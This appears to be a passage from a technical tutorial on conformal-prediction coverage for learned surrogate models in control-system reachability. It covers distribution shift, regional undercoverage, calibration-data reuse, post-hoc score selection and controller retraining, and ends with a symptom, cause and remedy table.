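Sometimes only the starting states change, while the loop and its noise stay the same. The engineer can recognise this case because coverage recovers in tests with the old starting states. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises the worst-case method for treating this case like a change in the system's behaviour.

Cauchois and colleagues changed only the inputs of nine regression datasets, along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Prediction intervals calibrated for 95% coverage often missed that target, even when the change was small.

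An engineer with a simulator can fix this by drawing new starts and calibrating again. With real flight data, the engineer can reweight the existing calibration scores if both initial distributions are known. Each score's weight is proportional to the likelihood of its start under the new distribution divided by its likelihood under the old one.

Suppose the one-state loop now starts uniformly between 1.5 and 2 instead of 1 and 2. Draws 1 to 4 get weight zero, and the other five count equally. For 80% coverage the rank is ⌈6 × 0.8⌉ = 5, so the radius is the largest of the remaining scores, 0.130 instead of 0.105. Reweighting cannot help if the new starts lie where there are no calibration flights.

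*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) handles changes across the state space by giving more weight to calibration points near the planned state and control input. A weighted sum of total variation distances bounds the loss of coverage. Stronger weighting reduces that loss but leaves fewer effective samples and can make the radius infinite.

### Poor coverage hidden by the average

Coverage can be low for some starting states even when the initial distribution has not changed. With the trained surrogate of the one-state loop and a radius of 0.105, the average share of scores within the radius is 81.6%. The share is 89.9% for flights that start at 1 but only 71.2% for flights that start at 2, where the surrogate is least accurate.

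The spacecraft study shows the same effect. The target was 90% coverage on average, but coverage of the orientation was 86.0% and 81.8% at the two ends of the distance range and above 90% in between. Under the shift to real images, the differences were much larger for position estimates. On the worse image set, coverage was 58.4% for the nearest fifth of the images and 0.1% for the farthest fifth.

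To find such regions, the engineer can group the test trajectories by starting state and compute the share for each group. Random test flights may include too few from some regions. For example, 10,000 random quadcopter flights include on average fewer than one that starts in the corner where all six positions and velocities are in the top fifth of their ranges. The engineer can instead start 1,000 simulated flights in that corner.

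A group's measured coverage can be low by chance. With 20 groups of 100 flights and a true coverage of 95% in each, the lowest measured coverage is typically about 91%. A second batch of flights from the worst group shows whether its true coverage is low. If it is, the engineer can calibrate by region or improve the surrogate there.

### Reused calibration data

Calibration scores tend to be too small when the same trajectories are also used to train the surrogate or choose the weights or axes. For example, if a linear surrogate with 13 coefficients per output is fitted to 100 trajectories with Gaussian noise and calibrated on the same 100, a radius meant to cover 95% of new errors in a single output covers about 91%. Coverage can fall further with a large network, which can fit its training data much more closely.

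Testing on fresh trajectories from the same simulator would reveal this. Testing on the reused ones would not, because the radius covers the required share of them by construction. About half of the fresh trajectories should have scores above the median calibration score. With 100 fresh trajectories and a large calibration set, usually between 40 and 60 should exceed it, and a count of 70 indicates reuse or some other mismatch.

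This comparison is especially useful for very small ε, because testing the radius itself at ε = 0.0001 takes tens of thousands of flights. However, a problem that affects only the rarest and largest errors does not show up in the median.

### A score changed after seeing the result

The guarantee does not cover the best result from several attempts, even if each attempt is valid by itself. This matters when a flowpipe just touches an obstacle, because the engineer may then want to try another score, remove an unusual flight or draw a new calibration set.

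If an engineer draws ten independent calibration sets of 19 flights and keeps the smallest radius, average coverage falls from 95% to 85.9%. With 1,000 flights in each set, it falls only to about 93.9%. To detect this problem, the engineer can repeat the calibration with the final score and new trajectories and check whether the radius grows. Keeping the new radius, even if it is larger, corrects the problem.

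### A retrained controller

The surrogate of Hashemi and colleagues takes only the initial state as input, so its predictions reflect the behaviour of the controller in use when it was trained. Retraining the controller makes both the surrogate and the calibration out of date.

For example, suppose the controller in the one-state loop used to halve the height at each step and now removes only a fifth of it. The state after one step is then 0.8x(0) + w(0), but the surrogate still predicts 0.45x(0) + 0.05. Its error at that step is at least 0.2 for every starting state, so every new score exceeds the old radius of 0.105. Recalibrating the old surrogate would restore the guarantee but give a radius of about 0.7. Retraining the surrogate as well would reduce the radius.

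Huang and colleagues' linear surrogate also receives the control inputs, so a new controller changes the prediction error only through the surrogate's inaccuracy. In their experiments, average coverage stayed above 99% after they changed the initial states and the controller.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated flights meet the target, but real flights do not | The simulator differs from the real system | Calibrate on real flights, or allow for a known limit on the shift |
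| Fresh simulated scores are mostly larger than the calibration scores | Reused calibration data | Draw a new calibration set |
| The radius grows when someone repeats the calibration | The engineer chose the score or the calibration set after seeing the result | Fix the score, calibrate once more and keep the result |
| Coverage recovers with the old starting states | A different initial distribution | Calibrate with the new starts, or reweight the scores |
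| The average meets the target, but some starting regions do not | The surrogate's accuracy depends on the start | Calibrate by region, or improve the surrogate there |
| Scores jump after a controller update | An old surrogate and calibration | Retrain the surrogate and calibrate again |
| Scores meet the target, but the flowpipe contains far more trajectories than required | Loose propagation or the Minkowski sum | Use tighter propagation or divide the initial set |
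| The flowpipe contains fewer trajectories than there are scores within the radius | Starts outside the initial set, or an error in the propagation | Check the starting states and the code |
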